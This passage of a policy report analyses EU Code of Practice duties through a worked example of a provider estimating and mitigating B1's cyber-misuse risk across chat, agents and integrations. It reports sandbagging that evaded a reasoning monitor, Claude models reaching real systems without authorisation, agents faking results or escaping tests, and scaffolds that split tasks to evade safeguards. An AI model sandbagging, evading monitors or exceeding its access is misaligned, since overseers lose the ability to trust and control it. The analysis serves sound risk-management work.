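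Integrations that nobody listed can change the total a lot. Suppose 20 more attempts a year reach B1 through a channel with no refusals or filters. Each has a 45 percent chance of success, so they add nine successes, raising the total from 18 to 27.

Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal site ai.rud.is. The Next Web gives the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic then revised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though ai.rud.is notes that none of the ratings that worsened rose above "low". An inventory of customers' products would not have included these contractors, so a provider also needs to list the people who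 help it train and test the model.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The Code sets no limit on acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, signatories write their own criteria and justify them in their safety framework. For cyber offence and the other risks that every signatory must examine, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. Signatories may also use risk estimates to define the tiers.

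B1 has reached Brandt's 40 percent tier for cyber offence. Suppose there is a second tier at 70 percent, which B1 has not reached. Brandt's rule for the lower tier allows release only if the expected number of successes, including a safety margin, stays below 20 a year. Brandt has to justify that limit separately, because it is a judgement about how much harm other people should have to bear, which no test can settle.

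B1's estimate of 18 is below the limit of 20. The next table shows how much each input could change, with the others held fixed, before the total reached the limit.

| Input | Value used | Value at which the total reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts made in the agent | 10% | 11.5% |
| Harmful requests that pass the agent's safeguards | 30% | 34.4% |
| Tasks solved in the agent | 45% | 51.7% |
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,111 |

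These gaps are smaller than the margins of error in Brandt's tests. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend to 36 percent for requests that pass and 55 percent for tasks solved, so B1 may already be over the limit. Attackers could also push it over by spending more. If B1 keeps gaining 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens, it will solve 51.7 percent of the tasks with about 56 million tokens each, costing roughly €28 per attempt.

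Brandt still has to add the safety margin. To account for under-elicitation, it raises the share of tasks solved to 60 percent, the figure it extrapolated for 200 million tokens. It also raises the share of requests that get past the safeguards to 35 percent. This allows for a 5-point decline in the safeguards, which Brandt includes because it estimated a 44 percent chance of at least one larger drop over its next two updates. The success rate in the agent becomes 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21, and the total rises to 4.5 + 21 = 25.5. If the agent's share of attempts also doubles to 20 percent, the total is 46.

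Brandt can't call this risk acceptable, so it can't release B1 in this form under Measure 4.2. Brandt has to restrict the release or improve the mitigations, and then repeat the assessment. The measure also applies if a signatory can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable. Brandt therefore couldn't release B1 based on today's 10 percent if it expected most customers to adopt agents within months.

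A critic might object that Brandt has combined several pessimistic values that are unlikely to occur together, and that a provider who always did this would never release anything. Brandt could answer by giving each value a probability and reporting the chance that the total exceeds 20. But it shouldn't treat the inputs as independent, because a better scaffold could help the model solve more tasks, get more requests past the safeguards and attract more users at once.

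Published results suggest that the allowance for under-elicitation sometimes needs to be large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63 percent on a test of hands-on biological knowledge, well below OpenAI's warning level of 80 percent. But Astra had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct to get an upper bound, the score was 90 percent.

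OpenAI also told Astra to underperform deliberately on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When the instructions told it to avoid detection as well, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. A provider therefore can't rely on such a monitor to rule out deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI itself concluded that it would probably not catch covert underperformance reliably. These results don't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

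The margin is hardest to set when the tests stop working. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident" in its assessment of an internal model because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a similar problem in Anthropic's February report, which based its assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Staff who use a model every day may know a lot about it, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and 16 is a small sample. A provider relying on this kind of evidence needs a wider margin than one whose tests still distinguish between models.

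A company can also make a risk count as acceptable by raising its limit. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Revising a badly drawn threshold can be reasonable, but outsiders would be right to be suspicious if Brandt raised its limit from 20 to 50 after calculating a total of 46. The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a signatory has updated its framework, so the AI Office would at least see the change.

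### Writing down the assumptions

Under Measure 7.3(1)(b), the provider must explain in the Model Report its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into systems. Measure 7.2(2) also requires the report to include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the case for acceptability "would no longer hold". Brandt can take these conditions from the table of limits above. It will have to recalculate the numbers for the version it releases, but it can keep the same form.

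An assumption such as "We expect customers to integrate B1 responsibly and with appropriate human oversight" is weak because it is unclear what evidence would prove it wrong. A checkable version would be: "At most 10 percent of harmful cyber attempts on B1 come through agents that can run code. We check this every quarter in a random sample of 1,600 flagged sessions. If the share exceeds 11.5 percent, the head of risk reopens the assessment within ten working days."

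With 500 sessions, the margin of error around 10 percent is about 2.6 points, so Brandt couldn't reliably tell an acceptable 10 percent from an unacceptable 11.5. With 1,600 sessions, the margin is about 1.5 points. Even with the larger sample, an agent that splits its work into harmless-looking steps may never trigger a flag, and Brandt would then underestimate the agent's share. Brandt should record this as an uncertainty.

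Some assumptions about integration are much easier to check. For example, an engineer can test whether a test environment has a route to the internet before the run starts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was running the models without cyber safeguards for testing, and another organisation's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. OpenAI has said it will give its outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work.

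Measure 7.3 also requires comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited, which lets the AI Office see how much would go wrong if the safeguards failed. Without them, Brandt would expect 900 × 0.10 = 90 successes in chat and 100 × 0.45 = 45 in the agent, or 135 in total. The safeguards reduce this to 18, so Brandt's case depends on them to prevent 87 percent of the successes.

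The report must contain all the test results that help explain the risk, including how scores compare across settings, so Brandt can't include the 10 percent from chat and leave out the 45 percent from the agent. Brandt must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, describe the limitations of its safeguards, and explain how it reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

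### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about integration

Providers send their full Model Reports to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires a public summary only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and lets signatories remove sensitive material. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, called Model Reports "basically system cards", the safety documents that developers publish with new models. System cards and the longer risk reports are therefore a reasonable guide to how companies treat integration, although companies may tell the regulator more than they tell the public.

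OpenAI's main finding about its Astra model takes integration into account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Following the same reasoning, OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but to limit advanced cybersecurity work at first to a group of testers.

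In the system card, OpenAI says that it tried several scaffolds and prompts where relevant, and that its results are a lower bound because longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more capability. It does not estimate how much more. To set a safety margin, a reader would need to know whether another scaffold might add 2 points or 20.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra acts safely in chats with connected plugins, where the model can take actions, and judged those actions as well as the final answer. It ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the filters it uses in production. These results are useful for comparing models, but using them in a calculation like Brandt's would also require knowing what the filters catch in each product. For external use, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever Astra uses tools. On 29 September, 26 days after the release, it added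 an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, so the original card's coverage of integration was out of date within a month.

Anthropic's risk reports start from the setting more often. One from 2026 bases its threat model on an AI model with "access to powerful affordances within an organization". The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 sets out separate pathways to harm, including one inside other AI developers, where Anthropic has much less control over the model's surroundings. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, includes a section on deployment and usage patterns in its evidence. This is closer to the kind of scenario Brandt wrote than a list of benchmark scores is.

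Anthropic has also reported "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some tests where Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 operated a computer directly, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In some cases the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic considered the overall risk of sabotage low but not negligible. A single overall rating is of limited use to a company building a computer-use agent, which needs to know how much higher the risk is in its own setting.

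## Choosing mitigations and dividing them between provider and integrator

Brandt can't release B1 as it stands, because its estimate of 18 successful misuses a year exceeds its limit of 20 once it adds a safety margin. (All of Brandt's figures are invented.) Brandt has to bring the total down and decide which safeguards to run itself and which to leave to the companies that build on B1.

Mitigations can make B1's risk acceptable, but they don't exempt B1 from the rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission will not accept mitigations as a reason to stop classifying a model as one with systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

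Measure 5.1 of the Code leaves the choice of safety mitigations largely to the signatory. Its examples include filtering training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, limiting access to vetted users, and offering tools that other companies can use to reduce the risk. A company can commit to mitigations before it sees its test results. The sample framework in METR's *Safety Security Framework diff* (2025), for instance, sets out the mitigations required at each risk tier, which makes it harder for a company to settle for whatever is ready at launch.

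### Changing the model, its filters and its limits

Brandt starts with the 60 harmful requests that got through in its coding agent. In 24 of them, B1 made tool calls for something it had refused to describe in words. More training on tool calls could fix some of these, and the improvement would apply in every product that uses B1, including those Brandt doesn't know about.

Training works badly when the model lacks context. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious page or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and the model never receives the harmful page or attachment, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Brandt has the same problem with the 18 requests that the scaffold split into harmless-looking steps. B1 could refuse those steps only by refusing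 a lot of legitimate security work.

An agent can have more context than a model in a chat window, though. If B1 builds the fake login page, writes the email and sends it, its record includes all three steps, and it might recognise the scheme. A scaffold that gives each job to a separate copy of B1 removes that context.

Brandt can change its API filters more quickly than the model, and they cover every customer whose requests pass through its servers. Eight of the 60 failures involved instructions in a file that the input filter didn't read, so Brandt can extend the filter to files. It can also review all of an account's past requests together. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is much easier than judging requests one at a time, because an account may contain hundreds of queries and an attack that has already happened can reveal what they were for. Such reviews would help with the split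 tasks, unless the attackers spread them over many accounts. The drawback is that Brandt reads more of its customers' data and will sometimes block honest security researchers.

Brandt could also cap the number of tokens B1 can use in a session. B1 solved 45 percent of hard security tasks with 20 million tokens and 30 percent with 2 million, so a 2-million-token cap would lower the risk without retraining. But it would also stop honest customers from running long jobs, and a criminal could save the agent's notes and continue in a new session. Switching off tool calling is a weaker barrier than it looks, because a scaffold can prompt B1 for the next command in ordinary text and then run it. The agent would be clumsier but would still work.

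### Matching access to use

A provider can also give different users different versions of the same model. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, so it could match the safeguards to the use without training a second model.

This kind of arrangement makes most sense when attackers and defenders want the same capability. A company that tests hospital networks for weaknesses may need a model that will write a working attack, which most other people don't need. If the provider offers only one version, it has to either refuse the testers or give criminals the same help.

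Vetting covers the customer but not everyone who reaches the model through that customer. It achieves nothing if a vetted security firm builds the less restricted version into a product that anyone can sign up for, or if someone steals a customer's password. Brandt estimates that a harmful attempt has a 45 percent chance of success through an agent with no safeguards, compared with 0.5 percent in the protected chat, so one leaked attempt adds as much to the expected number of successes as 90 attempts in chat. A signatory also can't base its Model Report only on the stricter version, because versions with different safeguards count as the same model under the Code.

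Brandt decides to offer unattended mode and long tool-calling sessions only to customers whose identity and business it has checked. Suppose this causes 70 of the 100 harmful attempts a year that would have gone through agents to move to chat. The expected successes fall from 13.5 to 4.05 in agents and rise from 4.5 to 4.85 in chat, so the total falls from 18 to 8.9.

Contract terms support this but can't replace it. They give Brandt grounds to close an account, and they can forbid a vetted customer from reselling access or require it to run certain safeguards. Law-abiding companies will usually comply, but the criminals in Brandt's main scenario won't, so Brandt doesn't count contract terms alone as protection against them.

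### A monitor run by the integrator

An integrator has information about its product that Brandt lacks. The retailer that built a refund assistant on B1 knows the assistant has no reason to scan a network, and the retailer's logs show what each command did. Brandt sees less of each product but can compare activity across all its customers, so it may notice the same attack in 40 accounts when no single integrator would.

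Suppose integrators run a monitor that stops 80 percent of the agent attempts that would otherwise succeed. The agent's successes fall from 13.5 to 2.7, and the total falls from 18 to 7.2. If half the agent traffic lacks the monitor, the agent's successes fall only to 13.5 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 8.1, and the total to 12.6.

The table compares this with each of Brandt's other options applied alone. It assumes that training fixes half of the 24 harmful tool calls and that the extended filter catches all eight harmful files.

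| Measure | Successes in chat | Successes in agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 13.5 | 18 |
| Input filter also reads files | 4.5 | 11.7 | 16.2 |
| More training on tool calls | 4.5 | 10.8 | 15.3 |
| Limit of 2 million tokens | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Integrators' monitor on half the agent traffic | 4.5 | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| Vetted access to long agent sessions | 4.85 | 4.05 | 8.9 |
| Integrators' monitor on all agent traffic | 4.5 | 2.7 | 7.2 |

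The monitor has the best calculated result, 12.6, but that figure assumes that harmful attempts are spread evenly over the traffic. Criminals have good reason to look for products without the monitor, and if they made 90 percent of their attempts through those products, the total would be 16.9, hardly better than doing nothing. In Brandt's main scenario, the criminals write their own scaffold, so they are the integrator and won't run a monitor against themselves. An integrator's monitor can therefore protect against people who abuse a legitimate company's product, but not against attackers who build their own.

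Brandt then repeats the calculation with the pessimistic values that gave a total of 46. A monitor on all agent traffic would reduce the total to 12.4, but a monitor on half of it would reduce the total only to 29.2. To get below 20, the monitor would have to cover at least 78 percent of harmful agent attempts, and Brandt has no way to guarantee that. Vetted access alone would reduce the total to 17.3.

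Brandt therefore relies on vetted access, which it can enforce on its own servers. It also runs the monitor in its own coding agent, where it is both model provider and integrator. Its contracts require integrators to run the monitor in other unattended agents, but Brandt counts those monitors in its estimate only if it can confirm that they are running. It could, for example, refuse long sessions unless the monitor sends a signed message, and occasionally test whether the monitor reacts to a harmless simulated attack.

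### Which safeguards survive a download

Most of these options depend on Brandt's servers. If Brandt published B1's parameters, it would lose the ones it relies on most.

| Safeguard | While Brandt runs the model | Once anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Works in every integration | Partly survives, but others can retrain the model on that material |
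| Training to refuse | Works until someone finds a way round it | Survives until someone retrains the model to stop refusing |
| Filters and account monitoring | Brandt can update them at any time | Lost, unless whoever hosts the model runs them |
| Limits on tools, tokens and copies | Enforceable, with some workarounds | Lost |
| Vetted access | Brandt can withdraw it | Lost as soon as one copy is public |
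| Contract terms | Brandt can close an account | Still bind law-abiding companies, but are hard to enforce |
| Integrator's monitor | Brandt can require it and check | Survives only where the integrator chooses to run it |

Brandt could delay this loss by offering B1 only through the API at first and publishing the parameters later, if at all. It could then see how people misuse B1 while it can still respond. But Brandt could not undo publication, so it would first have to show that the risk was acceptable with only the safeguards in the right-hand column.

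Companies that host downloadable models could replace some of what is lost. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Goemans and colleagues describe how cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, scan a selected part of the traffic for signs of misuse, or look for unusual spikes in computing. But critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules, customers who rent hardware to run their own models may keep the content confidential, which would prevent scanning, and a search for software flaws may not use enough computing power to cause a noticeable spike. The methods look more promising together, for instance if a cloud company inspected logs only when a content warning and a spike in computing coincided, though none of them would affect a criminal group with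 its own hardware.

The remaining defences work independently of the model. Email scanners catch phishing whoever wrote it, and companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor want most protection against misuse to come from such defences, and want developers to measure only the risk a model adds to what existing tools allow. They judged that added risk to be low for open models that find software flaws automatically. But their essay dates from early 2024, before models could carry out long attacks as well as the ones AISI tested can, so Brandt would have to redo the comparison.

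### What integrators must be told

An integrator can't run the right safeguards if it doesn't know what the model needs. Annex XII of the AI Act lists the minimum content of the information that model providers owe integrators under Article 53(1)(b). It includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, where applicable;
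- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed for integration, such as instructions and tools;
- information about the training data, where applicable.

The information listed in Annex XII is mostly what an engineer needs to make the model work. The list doesn't include refusal rates in agents, the token budget used to obtain a capability score, or the safeguards that the provider expects an integrator to run. The general duty to explain limitations may cover some of these, but Brandt could fill in every item without telling the retailer that Brandt's release decision depends on a monitor in the retailer's product.

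The integrator can't look this up elsewhere, because the full Model Report goes to the AI Office. *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, a response to the Code's third draft from the non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe, makes this complaint on behalf of start-ups, small companies and public bodies. The institute argues that these organisations depend heavily on model providers, most of them foreign, have little bargaining power, and would have no insight into the providers' risk decisions. It also objected that the draft documentation form withheld the architecture and data management practices from integrators. The Act gives that objection some support, because Annex XII lists the architecture and covers how providers select their training data.

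Car manufacturers have a method for a similar problem. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", a component designed without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, and the manufacturer checks them before using the part. A supplier of brake sensors might assume, for example, that another unit compares readings from two sensors and ignores implausible ones. If the car has no such unit, somebody has to change the car or the sensor.

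Brandt could give every integrator a similar list for B1:

- The scaffold sends each file and web page through the input filter before B1 reads it.
- A person approves any command that reaches an outside network, unless the monitor is running.
- The monitor receives the whole session, and not just single steps.
- No session uses more than 20 million tokens.
- The integrator repeats a short safety test when it changes its system prompt or tools.

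The retailer can check each of these conditions in an afternoon, and Brandt can use the same list in its Model Report. If the retailer can't meet one, both know which part of Brandt's case no longer applies. The list also doesn't reveal how the attacks on B1 worked, since that information would help attackers.

But the comparison with cars has limits. A brake sensor does one job and engineers know most of the ways it can fail, but B1's behaviour can change with a few words in a system prompt, so no list of assumptions will be complete. A car manufacturer also employs safety engineers and needs approval to sell the car, while an integrator of B1 may be a student who signed up with a credit card. Article 53 doesn't oblige integrators to check Brandt's assumptions. Suppliers of brake sensors also don't normally expect buyers to break the assumptions on purpose, as the criminals in Brandt's scenario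 would. The method is useful with honest integrators, but Brandt needs its own safeguards for the others.

### When an integrator becomes a model provider

An integrator that modifies a model can take on a model provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) counts as a modification. If a modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, the Commission treats that as a sign of a significant change.

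Suppose Brandt trained B1 with 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. A customer would reach the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. If the customer can't know or estimate B1's figure, it can use a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A company that becomes the provider of a modified model usually has to document only its own changes. If the model carries systemic risk, though, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. The original provider may also remain responsible, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

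The threshold is a poor measure of risk. A customer might retrain B1 to stop refusing with a ten-thousandth of its original training compute, and this would raise the risk far more than using much more compute to train it on Portuguese literature. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that downstream companies can make rules for the original developers ineffective by improving a model's capabilities or compromising its safety features. Orrick points out that compute is not the only criterion, so such a customer might still become a provider under the general test. But the European Commission describes the rule more narrowly in its answers to common questions, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold.

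An integrator that writes a scaffold almost certainly doesn't count as modifying the model. Scaffolding uses no training compute and changes only what surrounds the model, leaving the parameters as they were. B1 solves far more tasks inside a scaffold, which someone could argue is a significant change in capabilities, but the test applies only to people who modify the model.

If Brandt adds a tool for running code to B1, the Code treats the combination as a version of the model, but a customer who adds the same tool has not modified the model and owes no systemic-risk duties. The customer may have duties under the rules for AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose changes make a system high-risk may become its new provider, but it also finds that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine.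 For a general coding agent that makes large cyberattacks easier, Brandt may be the only company with a clear legal duty to assess the systemic risk.

### The dispute over the model layer

Microsoft argued during the drafting of the Code that model providers should not have to do this. The independent experts published the first draft in November 2024 and the second on 19 December. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* describes the second draft as twice as long and much more detailed. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent papers to the economy ministry in Berlin on 10 February and 8 April 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists.

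In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft asked for duties that providers can carry out "exclusively at the model layer". It argued that the draft went beyond the Act, which already regulates high-risk systems, and that a clear division of responsibilities would help innovation. It objected to testing a model for every existing and future deployment relevant to a risk. It also warned that monitoring customers' systems could invade privacy and conflict with the requirements of highly regulated customers. It said model providers should investigate reports from integrators and act on them where appropriate.

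In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft wanted the system context to become an "optional risk management indicator". It also wanted to drop the duty to document the computing power a model uses when it runs, because the Act mentions only the compute used in development.

The objection to testing every future deployment was sound, and the final Code limits the duty to what a provider can reasonably foresee. The privacy concern is also valid, since a hospital may have no lawful way to let a model provider read its sessions. The argument that the Act already covers systems is much weaker. The high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose, such as selecting job applicants, so they may not cover a general coding agent. A criminal group will also not carry out a conformity assessment for its scaffold.

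One of Microsoft's examples undermines its conclusion. Microsoft wanted to remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every provider must assess, because manipulative behaviour tends to emerge only after someone has integrated the model into a system. If that is right, a test of the bare model will miss the risk, which is a reason to test the model in a system. Microsoft concluded instead that the rules for systems should cover the risk, and cited the Act's ban on manipulative techniques. But the ban applies to people who use those techniques, and the model's developer can't learn from it how easy the model makes them to use.

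Narayanan and Kapoor share Microsoft's premise that, with a few exceptions, nobody can even ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their essay doesn't fully support either of the arguments this premise could be used to make, which are that model providers should leave safety to the people who know the context, as a company might say, and that a provider has assessed nothing until it has tested the model in realistic systems, as a regulator might say. Narayanan and Kapoor want defences outside the model, but they also think developers should bear some of the cost of harmful use, because developers profit from beneficial use. They admit that nobody has a good way to divide the liability.

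*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. Brandt's figures fit this view, since no single measure deals with all 60 failures and the best place to fix each one depends on who can see it. Goemans and colleagues divide responsibility in a similar way. They would leave most integrators alone, because most products add little to the model's capabilities. When a product makes the model much more capable, as a third party's coding agent might, they think its builder is best placed to take on at least some of the risk management. Model providers would still assess standard scaffolds and extra computing power, and would tell the builder what their tests did and did not cover.

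Smaller companies partly agree with both sides. Like the big providers, they object to paperwork. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German industry federation BDI worried about the cost for industrial users of AI. But a strict model-layer rule would leave small integrators with risks they lack the staff to assess. The appliedAI Institute for Europe asked for more information from model providers, and agreed in principle that the safety rules should not apply to modified models unless the changes could introduce significant new risks.

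Microsoft got little of what it wanted on this point. Recital (b) kept the surrounding system and inference compute in the assessment, and harmful manipulation stayed on the mandatory list. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported on 31 July 2025 that Microsoft had signed anyway. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had accused large technology companies of enjoying structural advantages in the drafting, but those advantages didn't settle this dispute in Microsoft's favour. *EU Anforderungen KI Anbieter* (2025), from the German digital association Bitkom, welcomed the final text as simpler than the early drafts but still criticised the assessment duties as very broad and vaguely worded.

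Brandt can arrange the monitor to fit the smaller companies' limits. If it offers the monitor as a service that is on by default, a firm with ten employees doesn't have to build anything, and Brandt can confirm that the monitor is running. A hospital that can't send patient records to Brandt would run the same software on its own computers and report only whether it is working and how many sessions it has stopped.

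## Tracking integrations after release and reopening the assessment

Suppose Brandt releases B1, with long agent sessions reserved for vetted customers and a monitor in its own coding agent. Without counting the monitor's effect, Brandt expects 8.9 successful misuses a year, or 17.3 with the pessimistic values in its safety margin, against a limit of 20.

These estimates can go out of date even if the model does not change. In Claude Code, the longest stretches of work between stops nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Better models therefore probably explain only part of the increase, and users' growing trust in the agent may explain some of the rest.

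### Monitoring and update duties

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to keep gathering information after release, mainly to find out whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. A signatory that offers an AI system built on its own model must monitor the model inside that system. Brandt must therefore monitor its model in the coding agent as well as through the API, rather than leave the agent to the product team.

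Signatories must consider eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding bugs, and records of customers breaking the terms of use, but they don't have to use them all. They must, however, give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. These evaluators may try scaffolds that the provider never thought of. The signatory normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

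Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The examples are:

- a condition that the signatory itself listed as one that would void its case has come about;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change, for instance through new tools or more inference compute;
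- its use or its integrations have changed or will change materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new findings suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

A new tool doesn't trigger an update by itself. Giving B1 a calendar probably wouldn't undermine Brandt's case, while giving it a network scanner probably would.

The deadline depends on who makes the change. If Brandt adds the scanner, it must finish a full assessment and update the report before customers get the tool. If a customer builds one, the deadline is a "reasonable amount of time" after Brandt becomes aware of the grounds for an update.

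Signatories must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless a model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed. This exception doesn't mention integrations, so a company could try to claim it while its customers were building very different products. But new integrations arguably change a model's affordances, and the general duty to update would still apply.

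Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within two days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

### A routine for B1

Brandt needs thresholds that fit the version it released. In its pessimistic case, a harmful attempt succeeds 21 percent of the time in an agent and 0.5 percent of the time in chat. Out of 1,000 attempts a year, the total reaches 20 when about 73 go through agents:

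73 × 0.21 + 927 × 0.005 ≈ 20

Brandt's best estimate is that 30 attempts go through agents, and its pessimistic estimate is 60. The agent share can therefore rise to 7.3 percent before the total reaches the limit. Brandt measures the share every quarter in a random sample of 1,600 flagged sessions. It reopens the assessment if the sample share reaches 6 percent, because the margin of error is about 1.2 points and the true share could then be 7.2 percent. If the true share were still 3 percent, a sample would almost never show 6 percent by chance.

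| Change | Signal | Reopen the assessment when | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools from Brandt | Release calendar | A planned tool can run code, reach outside networks or send messages | Product managers |
| More inference compute | Tokens per session and per account | Brandt plans to allow more than 20 million tokens a session, or one account appears to spend over 200 million on one task | Engineers who run the API |
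| More misuse through agents | Quarterly sample of flagged sessions | The agent share reaches 6 percent | Abuse team |
| A new third-party scaffold | Weekly count of accounts that send B1 the same tool descriptions | 1 percent of customers use it and it has features Brandt hasn't tested together | Abuse team |
| Weaker safeguards | Monthly rerun of the 200 harmful requests in the agent | More than 35 percent get through in two runs | Safeguard testers |
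| Incidents | Customer reports, news and incident databases | An incident with B1 or a similar model matches one of Brandt's risk scenarios | Incident manager |

The last threshold needs a filter because incidents are fairly common. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. Brandt should log every incident but reopen its assessment only for those relevant to its own case.

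The people who watch a signal shouldn't necessarily decide what to do about it. A product manager whose launch depends on a new tool has a reason to call the change minor. A company can meet the Code's duty to assign responsibilities with the arrangement in Measure 8.1, in which executives who run research or products manage the risk, another executive who runs neither monitors how they do it, and internal auditors report to the board or a similar body. At Brandt, the head of risk decides whether a change has crossed a threshold, and writes down the reason if it hasn't.

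Suppose the routine fails because the product team extends the coding agent's unattended mode from 8 hours to 24, classes this as a settings change, and tells nobody. A program that compares each day's longest session with the 8-hour limit in the Model Report would find the error within about a day of someone using the longer mode.

Without that program, the auditors might find it by comparing the product's release log with the Model Report's changelog. If they check 20 of the quarter's 200 product changes at random, they have a 10 percent chance of picking this one, so software should compare all 200. If the auditors miss it, the next six-monthly update might catch it. Otherwise, Brandt would depend on an outside evaluator, a customer or a victim to find it.

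Brandt can test the routine before it is needed. An auditor could raise a limit on a test account without warning and time how long the head of risk takes to hear about it.

### What a provider can see in each channel

| Channel | Usually visible to the provider | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Own product | Whole sessions, tools, approvals and interruptions | What users do with the results elsewhere |
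| API | Single requests, descriptions of tools, tokens per account | How requests fit together, whether actions took effect, any later human check |
| Cloud reseller that runs the model | Whatever the contract provides, such as total usage and reports of abuse | Individual customers, their requests and their scaffolds |
| Downloaded parameters | Public code, forum posts, research and incident reports | All private use |

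Anthropic's experience shows how much visibility a provider can lose between the first two rows. It can follow a job from start to finish in Claude Code, but on its API it has no reliable way to link separate requests into one agent's session. It also can't tell whether a trade Claude ordered was real or simulated.

This complicates Brandt's main safeguard, vetted access, because Brandt first has to recognise a long session. Brandt could require customers to label requests that belong together, but an attacker could start a new label every few minutes. Limits on total tokens and tool calls per account would be harder to avoid, though a group with many accounts could still stay below them.

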